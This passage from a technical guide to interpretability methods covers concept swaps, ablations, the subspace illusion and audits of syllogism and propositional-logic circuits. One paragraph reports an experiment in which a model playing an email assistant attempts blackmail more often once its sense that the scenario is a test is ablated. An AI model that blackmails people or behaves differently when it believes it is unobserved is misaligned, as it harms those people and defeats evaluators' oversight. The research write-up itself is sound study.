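If a model uses one representation of a country for many purposes, swapping it for another should change the answers to many questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the model's top output. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. Most failures came when the original concept was weak in the lens, partly because the swap inserts only as much of the new concept as there was of the old one. Swaps of number words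 worked poorly, perhaps because the model stores small numbers in a form that doesn't match their tokens.

### The same information in different tasks

Whether a model uses a readable concept can depend on the question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares an unused readout to a scoreboard, which records a game but has no influence on it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this possibility by giving Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question:

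| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |

The experiment used eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap reliably changed the answers only in the first two. The model must still use information about the language to continue a Spanish passage, so it presumably relies on another representation of the language.

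An experiment on line length in Sonnet 4.5 also shows the effect of the task. The researchers gave the model text with lines of roughly equal length and swapped every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties. When the model only had to continue the text, no number appeared in the lens and the swap did not affect where the model broke the line. When they asked for the line length, numbers appeared in the lens and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the length, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The line length therefore belongs in different rows of the four-outcome table, depending on the task.

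The effect of an ablation can also depend on the layer. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a passage that mentions croissants and the Louvre but never France. The model was told either to name the country the passage implied or to name a different one. Ablating the direction for the implied country in the later layers made the model less likely to name that country under both instructions. Ablating it in the earlier layers had little effect when the model was told to name the implied country, but when told to name a different one, the model named the implied country about five times as often as it did without the ablation. A test at only one depth, or with only one of the instructions, would have missed this difference.

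### A model that reasons in vectors

In latent chain-of-thought, a model carries out intermediate steps as vectors instead of written words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI, a method that trains a model to match the internal state the same model reaches when it writes out its working. Their main model was a three-layer transformer that took six latent steps between a start marker and an end marker before answering.

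In the basic task, the model receives three numbers. It multiplies the first by the second and adds 1, then multiplies the result by the third and adds 1. After each of these two steps, it keeps only the remainder after division by 50. For 7, 9 and 4, the first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, so the intermediate value is 14. The second step gives 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, so the answer is 7.

The logit lens showed the intermediate value at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. To test these positions, Liang and Pan then changed the second input and patched in activations from the correct run, one position at a time. They also let the answer position attend to only one of the markers and latent steps. Blocking attention to all of them reduced accuracy to 3.8%.

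| Position | Accuracy recovered by patching | Recovers most accuracy as the only open source? |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | Up to 100% | No |
| Step 1 | About 80% | Yes |
| Step 2 | About 70% in the earlier layers | Yes |
| Steps 3 and 4 | 0% | Yes |
| Steps 5 and 6 | 0% | No |

Steps 3 and 4 can supply the intermediate value when nothing else does, but patching one of them does not help, probably because the other positions still contain the wrong value. A researcher who only patched would classify these steps as readable but unused. That description fits steps 5 and 6 better, since the value was readable there but neither intervention recovered the answer from them.

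A trained probe could not detect the third input at the latent steps, and patching those steps after changing that input recovered no accuracy. At the answer position, the probe gave the third input a probability of nearly 0.85, and patching after the second layer recovered 100%. Because both methods worked there, their negative results at the latent steps are more convincing. The model evidently sends the third input straight to the answer position and combines it there with the intermediate value.

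With four or more calculations in a row, only the last one or two intermediate values were readable with the lens. The model may not have kept the others, because the task doesn't always require them. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50 gives only five possible results, so ten different earlier values lead to each one. About 59% of the multipliers in this task merge earlier values like this. When Liang and Pan divided by 41 instead, no multiplier could merge values, because 41 is prime. Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. Before searching for a hidden step, a researcher should therefore check whether a shorter method would work on most of the test prompts.

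### A right count and a wrong answer

Readable information may also fail to reach the output. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers over the three numbers. Yet trained probes could find the right count at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including when the model answered wrongly.

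Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the probabilities of the model's answer and the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added 7.5 points, nearly all of the late increase. They conclude that these components suppress the right answer.

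The gap alone is weak evidence for suppression. It was measured on prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer finishes ahead by definition. The gap also widens if a component raises the wrong answer without lowering the right one. For example, an MLP that always favours 1 would seem to suppress the right answer when the count is 2 or 3 and to support it when the count is 1.

Activation patching gave some further support. Restoring one last-layer head in Qwen to its value from the original prompt reduced the recovery of the right answer by about 10–15%. But Datta and colleagues found no head that clearly carried the count from the word to the end of the prompt, only small effects spread over many layers. The probes were also less accurate at the last token of the prompt, so the model may lose some of the information before any suppression happens.

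A more direct test would be to ablate the last MLP and see which numbers gain. If the MLP suppresses the correct count, 2 should gain more than 3 when the letter occurs twice, and 3 more than 2 when it occurs three times. If the MLP has a fixed preference for 1, 2 and 3 should gain about equally for any word.

### Removing many lens directions at once

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active Jacobian-lens directions at each position across a band of middle layers, rather than the direction for one chosen concept. They kept the directions for the ten most likely tokens in the model's normal output, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. Light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers. The heavy version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but the ablation disturbed most next-token predictions on ordinary text much less.

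They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, using the unmodified Haiku 4.5 as a reference for a weaker model:

| Little or no loss, even under heavy ablation | Below the level of Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Two-step questions |
| Choosing the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
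| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translation, summaries and sonnets |

On school mathematics problems, the model lost much less performance when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing the steps down probably reduces the need to hold them internally.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the results as a division between flexible reasoning and more automatic processing. The results in the table also fit a division by type of response. In the tasks on the left, the model chooses an option, assigns a label or copies from a passage, while in those on the right it has to produce the answer itself. Performance also fell on trivia questions, which often need only one act of recall. The model's fluent output on ordinary text is evidence against a general failure to generate words. Giving the model the same two-step questions with and without answer options would help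 separate the explanations.

This ablation also gives little evidence about which concept a task needs, because it removes ten directions at each position, and the ten differ between positions. It can show that readable content matters to a task, and single-concept swaps can then identify that content.

### Objections and a partial replication

In the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports a partial replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The results replicated for prompts in other languages and for misspelled words, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities. On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.

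Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly "France" plus "capital city", inserting "France" also inserts part of "Paris". The model could then combine "French" and "capital" in parallel without first identifying the country. Nanda doubts that this explains the Anthropic results, because there the intermediate swap worked in earlier layers than the answer swap. Still, the replication shows that researchers have to repeat the depth comparison for each model and set of questions.

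Nanda also warns that errors in the lens affect interventions more than readouts. An ablation along an inaccurate direction removes only part of the concept, so a small effect doesn't prove that the concept is unnecessary. Subtracting more of the direction may remove the rest, but it also increases the error and can disrupt something unrelated.

Another objection applies to experiments in which the model writes a long response. In one, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant with an opportunity to blackmail an executive. Gurnee and colleagues ablated directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number that attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that the ablation may have worked partly by stopping the model from writing those words, which would change everything it wrote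 afterwards. A useful control would block the words in the output but leave the internal directions intact. The same control would be useful for any reasoning task in which a model writes out its steps.

Other contributors consider how far the evidence supports a "workspace", a term from a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised systems. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors do not object to the term, and they agree that some representations in these models are unusually available for reasoning and report. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens picks out directions by their average effect on later words, so these directions might have broad effects even if they worked through separate mechanisms. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, write that the all-or-nothing entry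 into the workspace it predicts still needs a full demonstration, although later tests with ambiguous inputs point that way. Despite these doubts, a particular swap can still show that a concept affects a particular answer.

### The subspace illusion

An intervention along a direction can also change the answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem, often called the subspace illusion, in 2023. It can occur in a model with only three internal coordinates, whose output is twice the second coordinate plus the third:

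| Run | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Contrast prompt | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Original prompt, patched in the third coordinate | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Original prompt, patched along a mix of the first and second | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

In the normal model, the third coordinate determines the output. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is zero on every real prompt. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two turns the difference in the first coordinate into a change in the second, which reverses the output just as well as patching the third.

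Ablation can produce the same illusion. Removing the mixed direction from the original run gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, the same output as removing the third coordinate. A researcher could conclude that the model needs the mixed direction, although no information normally passes through it.

One check is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't affect later components and repeat the patch. In this example, only the second coordinate remains, and it is the same on both prompts, so the patch no longer does anything. Patching the first coordinate alone also has no effect. The third coordinate passes the check because it both differs between the prompts and affects the output. The risk is greatest when a researcher chose the direction by searching for a strong effect on the answer, because that search may find unused pathways as well as real ones.

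In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so the check may reject a correct explanation. They also attributed the reported cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The disagreement is mostly about when to call a result an illusion. A patch can work through an unused pathway, as the three-coordinate example shows, but a direction with some unused part may still describe a real mechanism.

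Lens directions could also produce this kind of illusion, because the Jacobian lens defines them by their effects on the output. However, it measures those effects over general text rather than searching for whatever changes the answer on the test prompts. In the two-step experiment, the averaged directions are further evidence against an illusion, because they came from differences between real prompts and their lens part kept its effect. Swaps at double strength are weaker evidence, because they can insert more of a concept than the model would normally contain.

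For the suppression head in the syllogism example, the researcher can compare the head's usual output along B on prompts with and without B. If the difference is about as large as the change the intervention makes, the intervention stays within the head's normal range. It is then safer to replace the output along B with its value from one of those prompts than to set it to zero or reverse its sign.

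## Two worked cases: syllogisms and propositional logic

GPT-2 Medium has a real suppression head much like the one in the syllogism example. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) describe it in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, an earlier version of *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*. They built a circuit around this head and called the circuit sufficient and necessary. Another team tested a circuit for propositional logic in a much larger model, using different methods that left different gaps in the evidence.

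### The syllogism task and its two contrasts

Kim and colleagues studied the syllogism "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C," which logicians call Barbara. They chose it because it is valid whatever its terms mean and because it is common in everyday language, so it has probably appeared in a model's training data. They drew triples of capital letters at random and wrote six prompts for each triple by reordering its letters, so their 90 prompts may contain only 15 different triples.

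They also made two sets of 90 prompts with words. One has true premises, such as "All men are humans. All humans are mortal." The other has false ones, such as "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Every term is a single token, so the positions match across all three sets.

The model succeeds on a prompt if it gives C a higher probability than B. GPT-2 Medium does this on 67% of the 90 letter prompts (95% confidence interval about 57% to 77%), compared with 50% for guessing between the two letters. The behavior to be explained is therefore a modest preference for C, not reliable inference. GPT-2 Small would have been a worse choice because its average accuracy over the three sets is less than a fifth of Medium's.

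| Contrast | Example | What it helps to find |
|---|---|---|
| Middle term | All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are | Components that respond to the repetition of B |
| All terms | All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are | Components that carry particular letters |

In the middle-term contrast, the premises no longer connect, so nothing follows about C. The best continuation is B, which repeats the first premise. In the all-term contrast, the researchers still compared the scores of C and B, although neither letter is in the prompt. In both cases, they ran the contrast prompt and restored values from the original run.

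### Finding the suppression head

With the middle-term contrast, two heads, 11.10 (layer 11, head 10) and 19.1, clearly contributed to the right answer. Restoring the residual stream at different positions showed that information moves from the second B to the position of C around head 11.10's layer. The position of C attends most to the second B, although the average weight is only 0.15.

Path patching then showed that head 11.10 depends on four induction heads, 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2. At the second B, these heads attend to the token just after the first B, here a full stop, where an earlier previous-token head has probably stored the letter B. The match works only if the same letter occurs in both premises, so these heads can signal that B is a repeat.

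Kim and colleagues applied the weight readout to the 26 capital letters to see what head 11.10 writes. The diagonal was clearly negative, as expected of a suppression head. Because the head attends to B, they named it the middle-term suppression head.

### Choosing nine mover heads

The all-term contrast shows how information about the letters reaches the end of the prompt. Restoring the residual stream at C favoured C, and restoring it at either occurrence of B favoured B. Information favouring B reaches the last position from about layer 10, and information favouring C from about layer 14. The model therefore first favours B, which would repeat the premise, and then shifts to C, the right answer.

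To find the heads responsible, Kim and colleagues patched each head's values, the vectors that determine what it reads from a position once it attends there. They compared the effects at C and at the two Bs:

PPD = |S(C)| − |S(first B) + S(second B)|

S is the patching score at a position, and PPD stands for positional patching difference. A positive PPD means the head acts mainly through C. If such a head also raises the overall score, it probably copies C. A head that acts mainly through B probably suppresses B if it raises the score and copies B if it lowers the score.

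The formula can misclassify heads because opposite effects at the two Bs cancel. For example, if a head scored 0.2 at one B and −0.2 at the other, it would appear not to use B. The attention patterns provide a separate check.

The circuit included every head whose absolute score was more than two standard deviations above the mean. Nine of the model's 384 heads met this threshold. Meeting it doesn't by itself show that a head matters, because about 17 heads would pass if the scores were pure noise, normally distributed around zero.

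The resulting account has four stages:

| Stage | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Long induction | 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Copy B to the end, because B followed "A are" in the first premise |
| Duplication | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Detect that B occurs twice |
| Suppression | 11.10 | Write against B at the position of C |
| Moving | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12, 19.1 | Copy C to the end, or in the case of 19.1 suppress B there |

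The other two movers, 17.2 and 23.10, also favour the wrong answer, but their attention is more diffuse. The paper gives head 8.1, a previous-token head, as an example of the heads that support long induction. One sentence in the paper lists head 11.11 instead of 11.1, so anyone repeating the ablation should check the published code.

### Results on letters

Kim and colleagues tested necessity by replacing the circuit's heads with their means one at a time, starting from the last layers. The logit difference fell consistently. To test sufficiency, they replaced all the other heads with their means and added the circuit's heads back, starting from the earliest layers. The logit difference returned to its original level.

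The circuit also passed both tests on prompts with numbers instead of letters, and on prompts with "Each A is" instead of "All A are". It therefore probably doesn't depend on particular letters or on the exact wording.

The appendix describes the model at each step of the sufficiency test as M ∖ (H ∖ H_j), where M is the full model and H_j is the set of heads added so far. H has to mean all the attention heads here, although elsewhere in the paper it means only the heads in the circuit. If it meant only the circuit heads, the test would ablate just those not yet added, so the last step would return the full model and every circuit would pass. The results rule this out, because recovery fails on some of the word prompts.

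### Words and beliefs

On the word prompts, ablating the circuit lowered performance whether the premises were true or false. Running the circuit alone restored much of the performance when the premises were true. When they were false, adding the heads raised the logit difference but never returned it to its original level. By the paper's definitions, the circuit is necessary for both sets of prompts but not sufficient when the premises contradict common belief.

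Kim and colleagues suggest that belief biases in other attention heads cause the shortfall, but its direction doesn't fit the simplest version of this explanation. In the example about pilots, the valid answer "blond" gives a false conclusion, while "people" gives a true one. Heads that favour believable statements should push towards "people", so ablating them should raise the logit difference above the full model's. It stayed below, which means that the ablated heads on balance helped the valid answer.

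Those heads might carry associations between particular words, or process words in ways that letters don't require. The two word sets also differ in variety as well as in the truth of their premises. The 90 prompts with true premises have 70 different middle terms, but the 90 with false premises have only 35, so a few frequently repeated words could strongly influence the second result.

As another check, they replaced only the subject, A. The choice between C and B should not depend on A, because any subject that fits the first premise leads to the same conclusion.

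| Prompts | Average fall in logit difference | Standard deviation | Fall as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.66 | 1.27 | 299.96% |
| Letters | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.35% |

If a fall of 0.66 is three times the baseline, the model's original logit difference on words was only about 0.22, or odds of 1.25 to 1. After the swap it was about −0.44, so the middle term had the higher logit on average. With 90 prompts, the standard error of the fall would be 0.13, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

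For letters, the average change in the logit difference was small because increases and decreases cancelled across prompts. On individual prompts, changing the subject letter often moved the logit difference noticeably, with a standard deviation of 0.64. The percentage in the table implies a baseline below 1.5, so a typical change was more than 40% of the baseline.

The subject swap shows that the whole model's answer depends on particular words. It doesn't show that heads outside the circuit cause this dependence, since the circuit's own heads also process those words. Repeating the swap with only the circuit running would test this. If the other heads are responsible, most of the 0.66 should disappear.

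### Fifteen valid forms

Barbara is one of 15 syllogistic forms that are valid without any further assumptions. Kim and colleagues tested the same circuit on all of them:

| Forms | Accuracy | Necessary | Sufficient | Right answer preferred on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datisi, Disamis, Dimaris, Barbara | 0.67–0.84 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Darii | 0.43 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Celarent, Fresison, Ferison | 0.53–0.59 | Yes | No | Yes |
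| Bocardo, Ferio | 0.18–0.22 | Yes | No | No |
| Baroco, Camenes, Festino, Cesare, Camestres | 0.04–0.24 | No | No | No |

The circuit is necessary for ten syllogistic forms and sufficient for five. The paper emphasises that the circuit is both necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model reaches at least 60% accuracy. That threshold separates Barbara, at 67%, from Celarent, at 59%, but with 90 prompts for each, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The circuit is also necessary and sufficient for Darii, on which the model's accuracy is 43%.

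The circuit is sufficient for the five forms that contain only "all" and "some", but not for the ten that contain "no" or "not". The model may need additional heads to handle negation. This would also explain the result for Darii, which accuracy does not explain.

In Darii ("Some A are B. All B are C. Therefore, some A are"), the model on average scores the wrong answer, B, above the correct answer, C. The circuit reproduces the full model's performance, including this failure, so a circuit can be sufficient in this sense without being able to do the task.

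### Other model families

In the published version of the paper, Kim and colleagues extended part of the analysis to other models and found a similar flow of information and similar suppression in GPT-2 Large and XL, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. In two small Qwen2.5 models, a suppression head works at the last position instead of at C. The smallest models they tested, including GPT-2 Small, did not show this pattern reliably.

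A model can have this pattern and still do poorly on the task. The researchers placed both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B in the group with a compatible circuit, but Pythia-410M answered 99% of the letter prompts correctly and Pythia-1B answered only 30%. They also chose the suppression head in each new model by hand, using its patching score and attention pattern. They ran the ablation tests only on GPT-2 Medium, so they haven't shown that the circuit is necessary and sufficient in the other models.

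### Auditing the syllogism circuit

The necessity result means only that performance falls when the circuit is removed. Kim and colleagues report the ablation results as curves, without removal or faithfulness scores, so it is hard to compare the circuit with others or detect a small shortfall. The curves still support the main contrast between full recovery on letters and incomplete recovery on false premises. A table of their endpoints would give the results of the four runs needed to calculate both scores.

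Five of the nine movers push the model towards the wrong answer. Ablating only those five should raise the logit difference, so the fall from ablating the whole circuit understates how much the helpful heads contribute. This also means the circuit can be necessary as a whole even though some of its heads make the model less accurate.

Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the circuit with random heads. This weakens the necessity claim most, because ablating a similar number of other heads from the same layers might also lower performance. It weakens the sufficiency claim less. The heads named in the paper make up about 4% of the model's total, and probably few random sets of that size would restore the full logit difference, but that fraction hasn't been measured.

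The researchers also evaluated the circuit on the same kind of letter prompt they used to find it, apparently the same 90, with no separate test set. New prompts would be easy to make, since 26 letters allow 15,600 ordered triples. The tests with numbers and "Each" are good evidence that the circuit is not an artifact of the original letters, but they don't give an unbiased score for the original task.

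All the MLP layers stayed active throughout. As with the indirect-object circuit, these heads are therefore sufficient without the other heads, but may not be sufficient without the MLPs.

The choice of mean activations for the ablation could hide the contribution of other heads. Kim and colleagues do not specify a separate set of reference prompts. If they averaged over the syllogisms, the means would preserve the fact that the second premise begins with a repeated letter, and the circuit could seem sufficient without a head that carries only this information. Averaging over prompts like those in the middle-term contrast would avoid the problem. Heads that carry a letter's identity are not affected, because averaging over many letters removes most of that information.

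The weight readout omits normalisation, so the size of the negative entries means little, but their regular pattern across the alphabet is still good evidence of suppression. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had reported how many of the other 383 heads also have a negative diagonal.

A bigger gap is that head 11.10 writes at the position of C, where the model is predicting the token after C. Its output can affect the final answer only if later heads carry it to the final position, and the paper's conclusion depends on their doing so. Patching shows that the head does influence the answer. Path patching from head 11.10 to each mover's values would show which movers pass on the suppression.

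Finally, the circuit might track repetition rather than validity. The middle-term contrast removes both the repeated B and the logical link, so it cannot separate their effects. A better control would be "All A are B. No B are C. Therefore, all A are". B is still repeated, but concluding with C would contradict the premises. If head 11.10 still suppresses B and the model still shifts towards C, the head is responding to repetition. Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism as error correction and say that it lacks abstract logical rules.

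### A circuit for propositional logic

The second case requires a model to select a rule as well as a letter. In *A Implies B*, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave models problems with two rules, three facts and a question. In one example, C is true if A or B is true, and E is true if D is true. The facts are that A and D are true and B is false, and the question is about C.

The model has to write a short proof beginning with the relevant fact, "A is true". To produce the first token, A, it must find the rule about C, ignore the rule about E, and then work out which fact satisfies the rule. Google's Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for about 83% of these "or" problems after seeing four worked examples.

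The contrast prompt changes only the letter in the question, from C to E, which changes the correct first token from A to D. The score is the logit difference between A and D. Hong and colleagues patched each head's output, then patched its queries, keys and values separately. A head's query at the current position and the keys at earlier positions determine where it attends, and the values determine what information it takes from there. If only the value patch changes the score, the head attends to the same positions on both prompts but takes different information from them.

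They found 13 heads in four families:

| Family | Heads | Typical behaviour of one head |
|---|---|---|
| Rule locating | 19.11, 21.7, 22.5, 23.12 | At the question letter, 19.11 puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule |
| Rule moving | 20.7, 23.6, 24.15 | At the end of the prompt, 23.6 puts about 50% on the question letter |
| Fact processing | 24.5, 25.7, 26.0, 26.12 | At the end, 26.12 puts about 60% on the right fact |
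| Decision | 28.12, 30.9 | At the end, 30.9 puts about 80% on the right answer letter |

These percentages leave out attention to the worked examples, and the last one covers only problems that the model answered correctly.

Hong and colleagues tested the proposed roles with further swaps. One swap reversed the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged but should direct a head that finds the right rule by its keys to the wrong one. Patching those keys disrupted the answer most in the groups that contain the rule-locating heads. Another swap made A false and B true, which changes the first token from A to B. On Mistral-7B, the keys with the largest effect on this change belonged to a group containing two fact-processing heads, with a score of 0.34 (1 is a complete change of answer).

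### What the 94% means

To test sufficiency, Hong and colleagues let the 13 heads run normally and set all remaining heads to their values from the contrast prompt. The circuit alone gave 94% of the full model's logit difference. They then removed one family of heads at a time from the circuit. They repeated the test on a similar 14-head circuit in Mistral-7B.

Because the contrast values point to the other answer, the ratio is −1 when no heads run normally. The faithfulness formula puts this baseline at 0 and the full model at 1, so each score is (ratio + 1) / 2:

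| Heads running normally | Gemma-2-9B ratio | Gemma-2-9B faithfulness | Mistral-7B ratio | Mistral-7B faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Whole circuit | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −0.97 | 0.02 | −1.02 | −0.01 |
| Circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.40 | 0.30 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | 0.17 | 0.59 | −0.25 | 0.38 |
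| Circuit without decision heads | −1.11 | −0.06 | −0.89 | 0.06 |

The paper concludes that removing any one family of heads leaves the circuit with almost no effect. This is true of the rule-locating and decision heads in both models, but not of Gemma's fact-processing heads. Without those, the circuit still recovers 59% of the range and on average slightly favors the right answer. Removing them weakens the circuit, but other heads in it evidently do part of the same job or can choose between A and D without them. In these problems, finding the right rule already narrows the choice, because A appears in one rule and D in the other.

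Removing families of heads also partly makes up for the lack of a comparison with random heads. Without its decision heads, Gemma's circuit still has 11 heads in the relevant layers, yet it recovers nothing. So keeping a dozen late heads active isn't enough to produce a high score.

### Auditing the propositional-logic circuit

The original and contrast prompts are identical up to the question letter. A head at an earlier position cannot attend to later tokens, so its output is the same on both prompts, and setting it to its contrast value changes nothing. The sufficiency test therefore leaves in place all the model's processing of the worked examples, rules and facts before the question. The 13 heads are enough to turn a change in the question into the right change in the answer, but not to solve the problem from the beginning.

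Hong and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They define the circuit as the part that is sensitive to the question, and they call testing the sufficiency of a reasoning circuit "a major open problem". They argue that replacing the early heads with averages or zeros might destroy representations that the later heads need, even if the early heads are not doing what one would normally call reasoning.

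The same limitation affects their claim that the model is "lazy", meaning that it does most of its processing only after it reads the question. Changing only the question cannot reveal processing done earlier. Swapping the truth values of A and B is more informative because it changes the facts. On Mistral-7B, patching the queries and values in the facts section after this swap had little effect, which is some evidence that the model does not process the facts before it reads the question.

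The necessity evidence comes mostly from patching heads one at a time or in small groups. Hong and colleagues did not remove all 13 heads from the otherwise intact model, so they did not test whether the remaining heads could take over. Removing a family of heads while holding everything outside the circuit fixed doesn't test this either, because any backup outside the circuit cannot respond.

The circuit may omit relevant heads. After the swap of truth values, Gemma's head 27.15 had a large effect and behaved like a mover. Head 23.13 also seemed sensitive to the facts, but found the right one less consistently. Neither head is in the circuit. On Mistral-7B, two rule-locating heads had only modest scores when patched individually, and their importance became clear only when the researchers patched a group of four together. Such redundancy would make testing the removal of the whole circuit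 particularly useful.

The Gemma test also let each circuit head act at every position from the question letter to the end, although the account has most heads acting at a specific position. Some of the 94% may therefore come from head activity that the account does not describe. The Mistral-7B test specified the positions more closely, and the score was still 98%. Both tests left the MLPs unrestricted, as the syllogism study did. Patching MLPs one at a time had mostly small effects, except for the first MLP, but this method can understate their joint contribution.

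### What each study can claim

| Evidence | Syllogisms, GPT-2 Medium | Propositional logic, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 90 per set | 60 per experiment in most cases |
| Whole circuit removed from the intact model | Yes, and performance falls | Not tested |
| Circuit alone | Full recovery on letters, shown as a curve | 94% of the logit difference |
| Values for the other heads | Means | Values from a contrast prompt |
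| Families removed from the isolated circuit | Not tested | All four |
| Where heads look | Attention patterns | Attention patterns and separate tests of queries, keys and values |
| What heads write | Read from the weights of head 11.10 | Not read in vocabulary terms |

Kim and colleagues tested whether removing their circuit harms the normal model and found that it does. They also have direct evidence about what their most important head writes. When they tested the circuit on false premises and other syllogistic forms, they found cases where it is no longer sufficient, which they would have missed by testing only on Barbara.

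Hong and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference their circuit preserves and how much each family contributes to that score. They also tested the proposed steps separately by changing the rule order, the facts and the question. Nobody has shown in the same way that removing the four induction heads from the syllogism circuit would stop head 11.10 from suppressing B.

According to their statement of limitations, the analysis rests mostly on attention patterns and would benefit from work "at the embedding level". In the syllogism circuit, head 11.10 attends to B and lowers B's score, so attention to a letter does not establish whether a head copies or suppresses it. Removing Gemma's decision heads shows that together they favour the right answer, but not how each one does so. A quick first check would be to apply the weight readout to heads 28.12 and 30.9 over the capital letters.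 If they copy the letter they attend to, as the name "decision heads" implies, both diagonals should be positive.

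## How far a verdict extends: other prompts, models and rival circuits

Kim and colleagues tested their syllogism circuit on forms other than Barbara and found some for which it was not sufficient. Held-out prompts from the original templates would not have revealed this. Any circuit that passes its tests may work on only one version of the task or exist in only one model, and other parts of the same model may pass the same tests.

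### Other versions of the task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures how well circuits transfer between versions of the same task. The researchers wrote 32 versions of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box). The versions differ in complexity, grammar or subject matter. For example, one indirect-object version has three people instead of two, and another uses letters instead of names.

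For each version, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. They then ran it alone on 200 test prompts from another version and compared its faithfulness score with that of the other version's own circuit. It failed to transfer if it fell short by more than the noise between repeated samples. They did this for 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

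| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some of these failures may be small, since any shortfall beyond the noise counted as a failure, but others are large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

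The seven pairs in the "neither" column are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for one task. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for adding three. Adding three numbers may require everything adding two does, plus something more.

A high score on varied prompts doesn't show that there is only one mechanism either. The researchers also searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts, with these results in Llama:

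| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well as the two specialised circuits, but it is largely a combination of them, since 28% of its edges are in both, 15% are only in the addition circuit and 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit. Using varied prompts to find a circuit therefore risks merging separate circuits, though they are useful for confirming one that has already been found.

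As a remedy, the researchers grouped prompts by which edges mattered most for each, then searched for a circuit in each group. On the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, at least 87% of prompts fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with 50% for random groups. On the other pairs, the groups' circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method seems to detect only clear differences.

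### Different edges, same computation

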